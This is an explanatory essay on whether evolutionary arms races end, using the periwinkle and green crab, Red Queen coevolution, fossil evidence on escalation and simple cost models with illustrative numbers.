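# Whether evolutionary arms races end: Red Queen coevolution, settled defences and what they suggest about competing AI agents

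## What an evolutionary arms race is, and what it means for one to stop

An evolutionary arms race is a contest between two lineages, such as a predator and its prey or a parasite and its host, in which each side evolves in response to the other. Prey that are harder to kill leave more offspring, so defences improve over the generations. Predators that can beat the improved defences then leave more offspring, so attacks improve too. Biologists disagree about where this leads. Some contests have escalated or gone round in cycles for as long as anyone has studied them. In others, a burdensome defence such as a shell, a toxin or life in a hiding place has stayed much the same for very long periods, even though the enemy remained.

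Part of the disagreement is about what "stopped" means. It might describe the armour, the death toll or the fate of a single animal, and it may be true of one but not the others.

### The periwinkle and the green crab

The green crab (*Carcinus maenas*) eats the flat periwinkle (*Littorina obtusata*), a small seaweed-eating snail of North Atlantic shores. Ships carried the crab from Europe to New England early in the 1800s, and it was first seen north of Cape Cod in 1910, according to Edgell's *The geography of inducible defence in a marine snail*. The crab usually tries to crush a snail first. *Predation scars provide a new method to distinguish native and invasive crab predation on mollusc prey* describes attacks in which green crabs' claws were mostly too small to break a whole shell, so the crabs attacked the lip of the opening instead.

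Periwinkles differ in shell thickness. If crabs are more likely to kill thin-shelled snails than thick-shelled ones before they breed, and if offspring inherit some of their parents' thickness, the next generation will have thicker shells on average. This process is natural selection, and shells in the Gulf of Maine changed much as we would expect from it. After about 84 years of contact with crabs, shells had thickened by 50 to 56% in two populations and by 82% in a third.

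Trussell and Smith, in *Induced defenses in response to an invading crab predator* (2000), took these figures from earlier work and questioned whether evolution alone explained them. They swapped young snails between a site in Massachusetts and one in northern Maine, about 400 km apart, and kept them in mesh containers for 90 days. They placed a live crab with a supply of snails above some containers, and only snails above the rest. The crabs could not reach the snails below, but the water carried their scent down. Snails beneath a crab grew shells 8 to 47% thicker than snails without one, and ended up with 14 to 42% less body mass. This kind of adjustment within a lifetime, called plasticity, needs no genetic change between generations. So some unknown share of the historical thickening may have been plasticity rather than evolution.

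In *Evolution in changing seas*, Corbett and Trussell (2025) describe repeating the experiment in 2018, twenty years later, with the same chambers. Average shell thickness had evolved upward, plasticity had eroded, and the reduction in body mass that came with thickening had almost disappeared. It is less clear how widely plasticity has been lost. Trussell's project summary at the oceanographic data archive BCO-DMO describes a larger experiment on 12 populations that also found no plasticity. But the abstract of a 12-population field experiment, which a US government repository lists beside *Evolution in changing seas*, reports that snails from both ends of the Gulf thickened their shells in response to crab scent. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the evolved increase in average thickness does not depend on which is right.

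(Corbett and Trussell call a defence "fixed" when a snail grows it regardless of danger. The word concerns a single lifetime. A population's average can go on rising when every snail in it has a fixed defence.)

### What makes it coevolution

All of this is about the snail, but for coevolution the crab has to evolve too. Coevolution is evolution in two or more lineages, each responding to change in the other. Most textbooks take their strict definition from a 1980 letter by the ecologist Daniel Janzen. Under that definition, one population must change in response to a trait of a second, and the second must then evolve in response to that change. *Don't ask "When is it coevolution?" — ask "How is it coevolution?"*, a 2023 blog post from The Molecular Ecologist, points out that the letter is mainly a warning about what fails this test. Two species may have traits that fit each other because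 only species with fitting traits could interact in the first place. Or one species may impose selection on another without anyone having shown the reverse.

Selection in both directions is called reciprocal selection, and it requires differences within each side that affect survival or reproduction. It acts through the particular traits by which the two species interact, which Brodie and Ridenhour (2003), in *Reciprocal Selection at the Phenotypic Interface of Coevolution*, call the interface. Here those traits are the shell and the claw. In a feeding trial reported in *Size selection by a gape-limited predator of a marine snail*, crabs of all five size classes ate every thin-shelled snail on offer, but they differed a good deal in how many thick-shelled snails of the same species they ate. A better claw therefore gave a crab no advantage against thin shells. Differences among crabs mattered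 only when some shells were hard to break, which suggests how a defence can create selection on the attacker where there was little before.

The evidence that the green crab has evolved in response to the periwinkle is only suggestive. Edgell and Rochette (2008), in *Differential Snail Predation by an Exotic Crab and the Geography of Shell-Claw Covariance*, found that crushing-claw size in the crabs and shell mass in the flat periwinkles vary together across populations. Coevolution would produce that pattern, but so would crabs that grew bigger claws on a diet of clams, if the snails then responded with heavier shells. The snail's response to the crab is well supported, but because the crab's response to the snail remains uncertain, the pair serves here as a clear illustration of the terms and not as a proven case of strict coevolution.

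Escalation is an increase over generations in attack, defence or both. The periwinkle's shell has escalated whatever the crab has done.

### Where the term comes from, and four ways a race can go

Dawkins and Krebs set out the concept that biologists still use in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which evolves a counter-adaptation. If this goes back and forth, the result may be "an unstable runaway escalation". They classified arms races independently by whether the contestants belong to the same species and whether both are trying to do the same thing. Cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks are in an asymmetric race between species, in which cuckoos evolve to deceive their hosts and the hosts evolve to detect the deception. Males competing for mates are in a symmetric race within one species. Dawkins and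 Krebs doubted that symmetric races between species matter much, since competing species tend to diverge rather than escalate. They also suggested that the side with more to lose from each encounter may gain an advantage by evolving faster, an idea they named the "life-dinner principle".

They gave four possible outcomes:

- One lineage drives the other extinct.
- One lineage reaches its optimum and so prevents the other from reaching its own.
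- Both reach a mutual local optimum.
- There is no stable end, and the two may cycle continuously.

Strictly, only the first three are endings, and of those, only the second and third leave both lineages alive. "Local" in the third means that every small change would make things worse, though a very different design might be much better. Their example of the third is flowers and bees, which is slightly awkward for a question about enemies because a flower and a bee both gain from meeting. It gives no particular reason to expect that a crab and a snail, which don't both gain, would settle in the same way.

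The optimum shell for one snail can also depend on its neighbours' shells. In the same feeding trials, medium-sized crabs ate about five small thick-shelled snails per trial when the only alternative was a larger snail of the same thick-shelled form, but only about one when thin-shelled snails were available. The small snails' shells were equally strong in both cases, but the presence of thin-shelled snails improved their relative security, meaning how well a defence works against the attacks it now meets. This advantage shrinks as thick shells become common.

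In game theory, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can displace once most of the population uses it. Write *W*(*y*, *x*) for the average number of offspring of a snail with shell *y* in a population where nearly all the others have shell *x*. Then *x* is an ESS if *W*(*x*, *x*) is greater than *W*(*y*, *x*) for every other shell *y*. (If the two are equal, *x* must do better than *y* in a population made up of *y*.) For an arms race to stop at this point, the crabs must also have an ESS, meaning that no rare type of claw can do better than the common one against the snails' shells.

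The definition describes a state in which a population would stay, but it doesn't establish that the population ever reaches that state. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) suggest that in many circumstances evolution is out of equilibrium much of the time. If so, the strategies biologists observe would be "staging posts" in a race still going on.

### Three modes of Red Queen coevolution

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species must keep evolving merely to survive among evolving enemies. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists now use "Red Queen" for continued evolution driven by other species, with no lasting gain in relative fitness. In *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues distinguish three processes that the term covers, which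 differ in the kind of trait involved and the kind of selection on it.

In the **fluctuating** mode, a parasite's success depends on matching its host, as a key matches a lock, and a few genes control the traits. Parasites adapt to whichever host type is common. Rare host types escape and spread until they become common, and then the parasites adapt to them. The frequencies of types in both populations rise and fall over the years, with the parasites lagging behind the hosts, and neither side becomes better armed overall. Variety persists within each population, and parasites tend to infect local hosts better than hosts from elsewhere. Brockhurst and colleagues give two examples, freshwater snails with their parasitic worms and water fleas with their microbes.

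Shells and claws belong to the **escalatory** mode. The traits are quantities such as thickness, length or dose, usually controlled by many genes, and the difference between the two sides decides an encounter. Ignoring any drawbacks, more is better for both. An observer would see attack and defence rise together as one new gene variant after another spread through each population. The race would also have gone further in some places than in others. For example, the thickness of the Japanese camellia's fruit wall and the length of the snout of the weevil that bores through it vary together from site to site.

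Brockhurst and colleagues accept that an escalating race may reach a stable equilibrium or end in extinction. It may also reverse, if extreme traits reduce fitness so much that both sides evolve less extreme ones before escalating again. In *Antagonistic coevolution mediated by phenotypic differences between quantitative traits*, Nuismer, Ridenhour and Oswald found that a model of such a race cycles only if the selection that the species impose on each other exceeds a threshold and some other selection pulls the traits back towards an intermediate value. There is less field evidence for the downward half of such a cycle than for the upward half.

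The **chase** mode also involves a match, but in traits that involve many genes and can vary in many dimensions, so the victim can escape in more than one direction. The standard example is lodgepole pines and crossbills, the birds that eat their seeds. The pine's cones can change in several aspects of their form, and selection then changes the crossbill's bill in response. Over time, the traits would change in no consistent direction. Each population would lose genetic diversity as successful variants spread through it, while populations in different places would diverge.

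A contest can shift from one mode to another. Brockhurst and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it. Resistance and infectivity both escalated for a long period, then stopped increasing, apparently because resistance had come to reduce the bacteria's fitness too much. But different types of bacterium continued to replace one another, as did different types of virus. Someone who measured only the strength of resistance would have concluded that the race was over.

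### Three things that "stable" can mean

That experiment shows that "stable" is ambiguous when applied to a defence. It can mean that the defence has stopped changing, that the death rate has stopped changing, or that the individual animal is safe.

Some invented numbers for the periwinkle illustrate the difference. Suppose a snail with a thin shell has a 40% chance of living to breed and then lays 100 eggs, for an average of 40. A medium shell raises the chance to 60%, but building it leaves enough material for only 80 eggs, for an average of 48. A thick shell gives a 75% chance and 60 eggs, for an average of 45. Selection therefore favours medium shells. If the crabs do not change, and one snail's prospects do not depend on its neighbours' shells, the medium shell is an ESS and thickness will stay the same. The death rate will also stay the same, with crabs eating 40% of every generation.

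In general, if *S*(*x*) is the chance of surviving with shell thickness *x* and *B*(*x*) is the number of eggs, selection favours the thickness at which *S*(*x*) × *B*(*x*) is greatest. At that point, a little more shell raises survival by the same percentage as it lowers egg number. If extra shell greatly reduces the number of eggs, the favoured thickness can be one at which most snails die.

The death rate can also stay the same while the defence changes. If claws strengthen and shells thicken at the same pace, crabs may kill 40% of the snails in every generation while the arms race continues. The Red Queen metaphor describes this situation. A steady death rate is therefore no evidence that a race has stopped. Deaths can also jump while shells stay the same if more crabs arrive.

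Safety for the individual is a stronger condition, and real snails reach it mostly by growing. In laboratory trials with crabs and snails from Lake Tanganyika in East Africa, *Snail susceptability to crab predation* compared six size classes in three snail species. Crabs killed snails only in the three smallest classes, and snails in the largest resisted crushing altogether. A species can therefore lose many of its young to crabs even when they cannot crush its adults. Edgell and Rochette compared the flat periwinkle with its relative the common periwinkle, decades after the flat periwinkle's shell had begun to thicken. The flat periwinkle's shells still bore scars more often, and crabs attacked and killed it more often.

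A *settled defence* is one whose level has stopped changing although the enemy is still present. A defence can be settled whether the enemy kills many animals or few.

Biologists have held three main views of how such contests go, and each implies a different future for the periwinkle. In the first, pressure from enemies continues, so shells and claws both grow stronger for as long as the two species meet. In the second, shells thicken until a little more protection is no longer worth the eggs a snail would give up to build it. They then stay at that thickness, with crabs still feeding on the snails. In the third, attack and defence go in cycles, so today's thick shells will give way to thinner ones and later return. A century of shell thickening in the Gulf of Maine is consistent with the early stage of all three.

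## The view that enemies keep defences under pressure

Evidence that the periwinkle's shell will go on thickening would have to cover far more than a century. Most evidence on that scale comes from fossils, and biologists have drawn two different arguments from it. One is Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis. The other comes from Geerat Vermeij, a palaeontologist who studies shells. He argued that enemies have become more dangerous over geological time and that their victims have had to respond, often with little effect on the enemies. People often treat the two as one argument, but Vermeij rejects Van Valen's, and his own doesn't depend on it.

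### Van Valen's law of constant extinction

In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), Van Valen compared the lifespans of 25,000 taxa (named groups of organisms, such as species, genera or families), according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He had wanted to show that a taxon becomes more likely to go extinct as it ages, but he found that age made no difference, according to Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth's *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017).

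The method is to take all the genera in some large group, treat them as if they had appeared at the same moment, and count how many survive after each interval. If the extinction rate is the same at every age, the number left after time *x* is

*N*(*x*) = *N*(0) × e^(−*ax*)

where *a* is the extinction rate. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula. Suppose there are 1,000 genera at the start and half of those remaining go extinct every 10 million years. Then 500 remain after 10 million years, 250 after 20 million and 125 after 30 million. Those 125 veterans are no safer than the beginners were, and half of them will be gone 10 million years later. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, the survivors fall along a straight line. The line would flatten out if old taxa were safer than young ones, and steepen if they were more at risk.

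The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life reproduces two of Van Valen's plots, one for extinct families of brachiopods (clam-like shellfish) and one for extinct genera of mammals. Both lines are nearly straight, but the slopes of such lines differ from group to group. That fits the law as Van Valen restated it in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979), which is that each group whose members live in ecologically similar ways has its own extinction rate, and within the group that rate doesn't depend on age.

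### From constant extinction to the Red Queen

This is odd if natural selection makes organisms better at surviving. A lineage that has had 30 million years to adapt ought to be less likely to die out than a new one. Van Valen answered that its rivals and enemies have been adapting too. He assumed that species divide up a fixed quantity of resources, so one species can gain only what others lose.

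Suppose three species share a food supply in portions of 40, 30 and 30 units. If the first improves and takes 46, the other two are left with 27 each. Their surroundings have got worse although the climate has not changed. They have to improve to win back what they lost, which then makes things worse for the first. If all three keep this up, each ends with about its original share and the same risk of extinction as at the start.

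Success in this argument means not going extinct. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post from Occam's Typewriter, points out that the idea changed when it moved from palaeontology into evolutionary genetics. The name came to be used for a contest between one parasite and one host, or one claw and one shell, as part of that later history.

The inference from the law to the Red Queen is also weaker than the law itself. A zero-sum contest could produce a constant risk of extinction, but so could droughts and eruptions that struck old and new taxa alike. Part of Van Valen's motive for the hypothesis came from the palaeontologist David Raup, who had noted that if species follow the law, families made up of random collections of species will not. For families to follow it too, extinctions within a family must tend to happen together, as though the same things were affecting all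 its members. Van Valen took this as a further reason to suspect interactions among species, but a change of climate can also affect all the members of a family at once.

### Disputes over the evidence

Several groups of fossils fit the law poorly. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) discusses the planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms whose shells have left an excellent record of the last 65 million years. Many genera were short-lived after large extinctions, which suggests that young genera ran a higher risk, and the risk rose again for old ones. Large mammals and large molluscs of temperate seas have also been more vulnerable to extinction than their smaller relatives. The magazine Nautilus has since reported on a University of Zurich study that modelled data from 20,000 shark and ray fossils covering 145 million years and refuted the law for that group.

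Van Valen thought that formal tests of straightness were futile because known biases in the data bend the lines. Families of sea urchins, for example, seem to die out faster at great ages, mainly because many of them originated too recently to have reached those ages. But his own simulations also weaken the evidence for the law. When he combined equal-sized groups whose extinction rates differed by less than about a factor of three, the mixture was hard to detect, so a nearly straight line can hide considerable variation in risk. The law is probably a fair approximation for some groups and wrong for others, so it is weak support for a claim about all of life.

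Vermeij and Roopnarine's objection to the zero-sum assumption is more serious. The supply of phosphate limits how much can grow in the sea, and its concentration in seawater was nearly seven times higher from the Cretaceous onward than from the Cambrian to the Jurassic. When more phosphate is available, predators and prey can both improve at once. That counts against Van Valen's explanation, but it makes escalation easier, because both sides have the resources to develop better weapons and defences.

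Vermeij and Roopnarine also deny that species adapt continuously. Fossil species commonly stay much the same for tens of thousands to millions of years. To test how often interactions would produce continuous change, they built a game with three species, each with a single trait. When one species changes, it pushes the trait of each of the others in one of two directions. That makes six influences and 64 possible arrangements. In three arrangements, all three species kept changing in one direction forever. In eight, the species that changed first stayed the same in the long run while the other two kept changing in one direction. In the remaining 53, every species either stayed the same or moved back and forth.

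They infer from this that fewer than 5% of three-species interactions would fit the Red Queen. The inference works only if all 64 arrangements are about equally common in nature, which can't be established by counting them. They also class moving back and forth as stability, although endless cycling is a standard mode of Red Queen coevolution.

### The Court Jester

The rival Court Jester hypothesis, which the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named in 1999, is that physical events such as changes in climate, movements of the continents and asteroid impacts set off most of the major changes in life. On this view, competitors and enemies may matter a great deal over short periods, but they rarely start the large changes that happen over millions of years.

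Žliobaitė and colleagues tried to separate the influence of competition from that of environmental change in large fossil mammals. A genus typically spreads to more and more sites, reaches a peak and then declines. They measured competition by the average number of genera per site, and environmental change by the average height of the animals' tooth crowns, which indicates how productive the local vegetation was. They then calculated how closely each measure correlated with the share of genera at their peak and the share going extinct.

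| Region (number of time intervals) | Competition and peaks | Environment and peaks | Competition and extinctions | Environment and extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America (18) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Europe (13) | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Turkana Basin, Africa (6) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Žliobaitė and colleagues conclude that competition ends a group's expansion, and that environmental change is more likely to cause its extinction once it has become rare. The North American and European figures fit this well. The Turkana figures don't separate the two influences at all, but they cover only six intervals. Competition here means crowding, so the study offers little evidence about predators and their prey.

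Even if the Court Jester hypothesis were entirely correct, much of the case that enemies drive the evolution of armour would remain. Crabs that had never driven a snail species extinct could still select for thicker shells, simply by killing thin-shelled snails more often than thick-shelled ones in every generation. Vermeij and Roopnarine think that organisms seldom cause extinctions except on islands and in lakes, because victims usually survive in places where a new enemy is absent or ineffective. But they strongly agree that organisms are important agents of selection.

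### Vermeij's escalation hypothesis

Vermeij proposed in 1987 that predators, competitors and other enemies grow more powerful over time and drive the biggest evolutionary changes in their victims. In *Ancient attack marks show ocean predators got scarier*, Milius lists thick shells, spines, mobility, burrowing and toxins among the changes biologists have explained this way.

Escalation in this stricter sense is evolution driven by enemies. Dietl and Kelley (2002), in *The Fossil Record of Predator-Prey Arms Races*, explain that in coevolution the prey also drive the evolution of their predators. In escalation the prey have little influence on their predators' evolution, unless they are dangerous to attack. A green crab that eats clams, mussels and several kinds of snail may not evolve a different claw just because one of those snails has evolved a thicker shell. Rival crabs, and the fish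 and birds that eat crabs, may affect its evolution more.

The two processes can also operate together on different timescales. Dietl and Kelley suggest that prey probably exert some selection on their predators in the short term, but that predators control the overall direction of evolution in the long term because the two sides have unequal control over resources. To tell the processes apart in fossils, researchers have to consider the other species that were present.

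This inequality is the best reason to expect that defences will stay under pressure. A race between only two species could stop at a local optimum for both. A snail is worse off if its predator is evolving in response to other species. Even if its shell works well against today's crabs, later crabs may be able to break it because they have evolved stronger claws for fighting one another.

Vermeij and Roopnarine think that interactions between species mostly keep traits as they are, partly because improving one function usually makes another worse. Major improvements come in bursts, when a warmer climate or a larger supply of nutrients loosens those limits.

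### The Mesozoic marine revolution

The best-known such burst took place in the Mesozoic, the era of the dinosaurs. It began in the Jurassic and sped up in the Cretaceous, which started about 145 million years ago. In *The Mesozoic Marine Revolution*, Vermeij (1977) argued that snail shells became sturdier as predators became better at breaking them.

Some weak shell designs became rarer. Many early snails had an umbilicus, a hollow in the base of the shell left where the turns of the coil don't fully overlap. Vermeij estimated that 74% of genera had one in a superfamily that lived mostly in the Palaeozoic era and the early part of the Mesozoic era that followed, compared with 58 to 60% in a later superfamily. Large snails with flat coils, like a rolled-up hose, were common on ancient sea floors, but living marine snails of that shape are usually less than half a centimetre across. Vermeij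 also counted 18 to 20 Palaeozoic genera with open coils, whose turns don't touch at all. Today only about one marine snail species in 2,200 has an open coil. Most of these species live in very deep water, or in sand alongside relatives of corals and jellyfish, where shell-crushing is probably uncommon.

Evidence from living snails supports the link between shell shape and safety. A West Indian snail with a large umbilicus is vulnerable to crabs at larger sizes than a related Pacific snail with a smaller umbilicus.

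Meanwhile, stronger shells spread. Snails with long narrow openings, teeth on the outer lip, and prominent ribs or spines are mostly Cretaceous or later. Spines and teeth are hard to add because, as the shell coils, old ones can end up inside the opening and obstruct the body. Many of the later snails could dissolve and remodel parts of the shell's interior, which let them combine several defences. In most earlier snails, one defence compromised another.

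The predators' abilities developed over roughly the same period. Crabs arose in the Jurassic, but Vermeij dated their ability to break shells to the very end of the Cretaceous or just after. Teleosts, the group that includes most living fish, arose in the Triassic, at the start of the Mesozoic, but did not break shells until the Late Cretaceous or slightly later. Snails that drill through shells also appeared in the Late Cretaceous.

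The timing fits, but Vermeij wrote only that the sturdier shells were "perhaps in response to" these predators. Sharks and other fish with crushing teeth had existed long before, and their effect is hard to assess. Strong shells can also become common either because snails within a lineage evolve them or because lineages with weak shells die out while better-defended ones multiply. Vermeij thought the second process played a large part in the revolution. It doesn't require any one population to have evolved thicker shells generation after generation, the way the periwinkle did.

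Vermeij could not say what started the upheaval. The breakup of the continents and a long mild climate may have helped, but both separated regions and mild climates had occurred earlier without comparable effects. Bristle worms and several groups of shellfish from harsh or marginal habitats seem to have stayed much the same throughout.

Before the revolution, marine communities had kept their basic character for more than 300 million years. Vermeij described this as an interval of "equilibrium" (his quotation marks), in which species evolved more powerful or elaborate versions of a few designs but very few new designs. Then many of the old ways of life became unworkable or survived only in marginal places. So even a very long period of relative stability does not guarantee that a defence will remain adequate. The revolution is also not evidence that escalation had been continuous.

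### Holes in Cambrian shells

The Mesozoic evidence compares whole faunas. To follow an arms race within one species, researchers need many specimens of different ages that preserve traces of both attack and defence. *Adaptive responses in Cambrian predator and prey highlight the arms race* (Bicknell, Campione and colleagues, 2025) describes such a series from South Australia. The prey, *Lapworthella fasciculata*, was a distant relative of the brachiopods and lived 517 million years ago, early in the Cambrian.

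Only small, hard pieces of its skeleton survive, from slightly larger than a grain of sand to just smaller than an apple seed, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Study Reveals Oldest-Known Evolutionary “Arms Race”* (2025). More than 200 of the pieces have holes. The attacker that made them is unknown but was most likely a soft-bodied mollusc or worm.

Bicknell and colleagues used time-series analyses and regression models to compare the thickness of the pieces with the share that had holes. That share increased over time and tended to be higher when the pieces were thicker, but the two did not rise steadily together. ScienceAlert's *Earliest Evolutionary Arms Race Found in Tiny Humble Shells* describes an early round of attacks, after which the shells thickened and holes became less frequent. The share with holes later reached almost 4%, before thickness increased again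 and the share fell to around 2%.

Bicknell and colleagues interpret this as the oldest known arms race within a population, with the prey building thicker shells and the predator becoming better at piercing them. The thickening is good evidence that the prey responded to attack. The evidence that the predator improved is less direct, because it is inferred from the holes. A larger number of predators could have made more holes without getting better at piercing shells, provided they could already pierce the thicker ones.

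The defence grew thicker over a geologically short time. A longer series might have shown thickness continuing to rise, levelling off or falling, so the finding is compatible with a race that later stopped.

### The long record of drill holes

A much longer record comes from the holes that predators drill through shells to eat the animals inside. Klompmaker, Kowalewski and colleagues (2017), in *Increase in predator-prey size ratios throughout the Phanerozoic history of marine ecosystems*, used the size of these holes to estimate the size of the predators. They first checked the method on 556 modern drillers and found that larger holes generally come from larger animals. They then examined holes in nearly 7,000 fossil shells.

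Over about 450 million years, the average hole grew from 0.35 to 3.25 millimetres, while the drilled prey showed no trend in body size. As Milius reports, the ratio of hole size to prey size became 67 times greater. (The average hole became only about nine times as wide. But a hole nine times as wide has 81 times the area, so the figures are compatible if the ratio compares areas.)

Klompmaker and colleagues partly attribute the predators' growth to their food. Brachiopods became scarcer, while clams and other molluscs, which usually have more flesh, became abundant. Prey also became more densely packed on the sea floor, so larger drillers could find enough to eat even though individual prey were no bigger. The Florida Museum's *Drill holes in fossil shells point to bigger predators* describes how hunting and drilling exposed the drillers to their own enemies, crabs and fish, a risk they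 could reduce by choosing small, easy prey.

We would expect this finding if enemies escalate without much influence from their victims. The finding fits less well with a race in which predator and prey keep pace, at least in size. Vermeij called the drill-hole story "very convincing".

But size leaves out much of the defence. According to Milius, a typical predatory snail drills only 0.01 to 0.02 millimetres into a mollusc's shell in an hour. An extra millimetre of shell would take it another 50 to 100 hours, during which its own enemies might find it. Prey could have become much better protected without growing any larger. The 67-fold increase in relative size therefore doesn't mean that the danger rose 67-fold, or that drillers killed a growing share of their prey.

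The record also combines many different animals. By Vermeij's 1977 dates, the main groups of drilling snails alive today began drilling in the Late Cretaceous, so other animals must have made the earliest holes. Some of the increase may have come from large kinds of driller replacing small ones. Any one lineage of drillers and the shells of its prey could have stayed the same size for millions of years while the average size across all drillers went up.

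The drill holes are strong evidence that drilling predators became larger over the long run, but they don't show that escalation must continue. If Klompmaker and colleagues are right about the cause, the increase depended on a growing supply of food, and we have no reason to assume it would have continued otherwise.

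## The view that costs bring arms races to rest

A drilling snail can grow large only if it finds enough food, and a periwinkle that thickens its shell has less material left for eggs. Most weapons and defences require resources in a similar way, and on this view that demand eventually stops the race.

The case for this view is mostly mathematical. A series of fossils can show that a shell stopped thickening, but not that costs stopped it. Models can show whether costs are able to stop a race. They often are, but it depends on how steeply the costs rise and whether predator and prey numbers hold steady.

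### Early models

In 1984 the ecologist Nils Stenseth and the evolutionary theorist John Maynard Smith turned Van Valen's argument into equations to ask whether species would go on evolving if their physical environment never changed. They described each species by its *lag load*, the gap in fitness between the best possible type of that species and its average member. A species narrows its own gap by evolving, but this makes life harder for other species and widens their gaps.

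In a simplified version with invented numbers, two species each have a lag of 10 units and close a tenth of their lag every thousand generations. If each unit closed by one species adds half a unit to the other's lag, both lags fall from 10 to 9.5, then to about 9, and evolution eventually stops. If each unit closed adds a whole unit, both lags stay at 10 and both species evolve forever, as the Red Queen hypothesis requires. If it adds two units, the lags grow to 11, then 12.1, and keep growing until a species dies out.

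Stenseth and Maynard Smith concluded that endless evolution and stasis (an end to change) were both possible, and that researchers would need fossil evidence to tell which occurs.

In the two-species version, endless evolution looks like a fluke, because it needs an exact balance. In 1987, Michael Rosenzweig, Joel Brown and Thomas Vincent argued that the lag-load model had excluded the Red Queen only because it allowed species to become infinitely badly adapted. When they removed that possibility, the model produced continued evolution. But we can't use a model of lags to tell whether snails' shells are getting thicker, because snails with very different shells can have the same lag.

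In 1986 the ecologist Peter Abrams argued that mathematical models of predators and prey did not generally support the arms-race picture, often because the predators did not respond to better defences by evolving better attacks.

Suppose that a crab's catch is its claw strength multiplied by the snails' vulnerability and by the number of snails. If shells thicken and vulnerability halves, crabs go hungry and become fewer, so snails become more common. Eventually there are twice as many snails as before, and each remaining crab catches as much as it used to. A claw that is 10% stronger still adds 10% to the same catch. If it also costs the same as before, selection favours the same claw strength as when shells were thin. Claws may change while the populations adjust, but they then return to their old strength.

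In later multiplicative models, whenever the populations settled down, prey again evolved better escape in response to better capture, but predators responded to better escape only temporarily. When the populations kept oscillating, predators often evolved a higher average capture rate. The result depends on the multiplicative assumption, which may be wrong for crabs and periwinkles. In the feeding trials with green crabs, a better claw was an advantage only against thick shells.

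Rosenzweig, Brown and Vincent replaced lag loads with actual traits. They assumed that a trait evolves faster the more steeply fitness rises as the trait changes, and they simulated two or three species with up to five traits evolving at once. Traits with no upper limit that were always better when more extreme kept evolving forever. Traits that had a limit, or that could improve only by making another trait worse, settled at an evolutionarily stable strategy. Both could happen in the same simulation, so a snail's shell, for example, could stop changing while an unlimited trait in the same snail continued to evolve.

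Rosenzweig and colleagues cautioned that unlimited traits may not exist. If they don't, the Red Queen result applies to nothing in nature, while the stable result applies to real organisms. The researchers expected long periods without change, broken when a lineage escaped one of the compromises that had constrained its traits. The Mesozoic snails that could remodel their shells, and so combine several defences, may be an example.

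The caveat is a good argument against endless escalation, but it is less useful for predicting when a particular race will stop, because the limit may still be very far off.

### A worked example

The following model illustrates how a cost can stop a race. It uses invented numbers and doesn't describe any real species.

Let *u* be the prey's defence and *v* the predator's attack, measured on the same scale. An attack succeeds with probability

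*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*u* − *v*))

Half of all attacks succeed when the two are equal, 27% when defence is one unit ahead, and 12% when it is two units ahead. The prey loses 4*P* + *cu*²/2, and the predator gains 4*P* − *cv*²/2. The 4 is the stake, the fitness that a successful attack transfers from prey to predator. (Real stakes are often unequal, which a later section covers.) The number *c* scales the fitness cost of arms. This cost grows with the square of the level of arms, so each unit adds more than the last. With *c* = 1, the first unit of defence adds 0.5 and the second adds another 1.5.

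The race can stop only where a tiny increase brings exactly as much as it costs. A little more defence lowers *P* at the rate *P*(1 − *P*), so it saves the prey 4*P*(1 − *P*) per unit. A little more attack raises *P* at the same rate, so it earns the predator the same amount. The extra cost per unit is *cu* for the prey and *cv* for the predator. At a resting point, therefore,

4*P*(1 − *P*) = *cu*  and  4*P*(1 − *P*) = *cv*

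The left-hand sides are identical, so *u* and *v* must be equal. Half of all attacks then succeed, so *P* = ½ and 4*P*(1 − *P*) = 1. Both traits therefore settle at 1/*c*.

With *c* = 1, defence and attack both settle at 1. The prey loses 2 from attacks and 0.5 from the cost of its defence, a total of 2.5. Mutants with a defence of 1.2 or 0.8 do slightly worse, losing 2.521 and 2.519 respectively. A predator also does worse if its attack is slightly above or below 1, and larger changes are worse still for either species.

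The two populations would also reach that point. Suppose both start with no arms, and each trait moves every generation by a tenth of the gap between the benefit and the cost of a tiny increase. Both traits rise from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.27 over the first three generations, and eventually level off at 1.

If the burden of arms is halved, so that *c* = 0.5, both traits settle at 2 and half of all attacks still succeed. But each side now loses 0.5 × 2²/2 = 1 to its arms instead of 0.5, so the prey loses 3 in total and the predator gains only 1. Both are worse off than before because each has twice as much in arms and neither has gained an advantage. They would do best with no arms, when half of all attacks would again succeed, the prey would lose 2 and the predator would gain 2. Selection would not leave them there, since any prey with a little defence would do better than its neighbours.

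Suppose, finally, that *c* is still 0.5 but something prevents attack from rising above 1. A crab's claw might be unable to grow further without making the crab too slow, for instance. The predator would benefit from a stronger attack but can't evolve one. Only the prey's condition now has to hold:

4*P*(1 − *P*) = 0.5*u*, with *v* = 1

This equation has no neat solution, but we can solve it approximately by trying values of *u*. At *u* = 1.7, the benefit of a little more defence is 0.89 and the cost is 0.85, so defence rises. At *u* = 1.8, the benefit is 0.86 and the cost is 0.90, so defence falls. Benefit and cost are equal near *u* = 1.75, where about 32% of attacks succeed.

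| Case | Defence | Attack | Attacks that succeed | Prey's loss | Predator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| *c* = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| *c* = 0.5, attack at most 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 32% | 2.05 | 1.04 |

When arms take this many resources, the limit on attack leaves even the predator slightly better off, because it saves more on weapons than it loses in food. The prey is much better off, though far from safe. More defence would further cut its losses to predators, but would use more resources than it saved.

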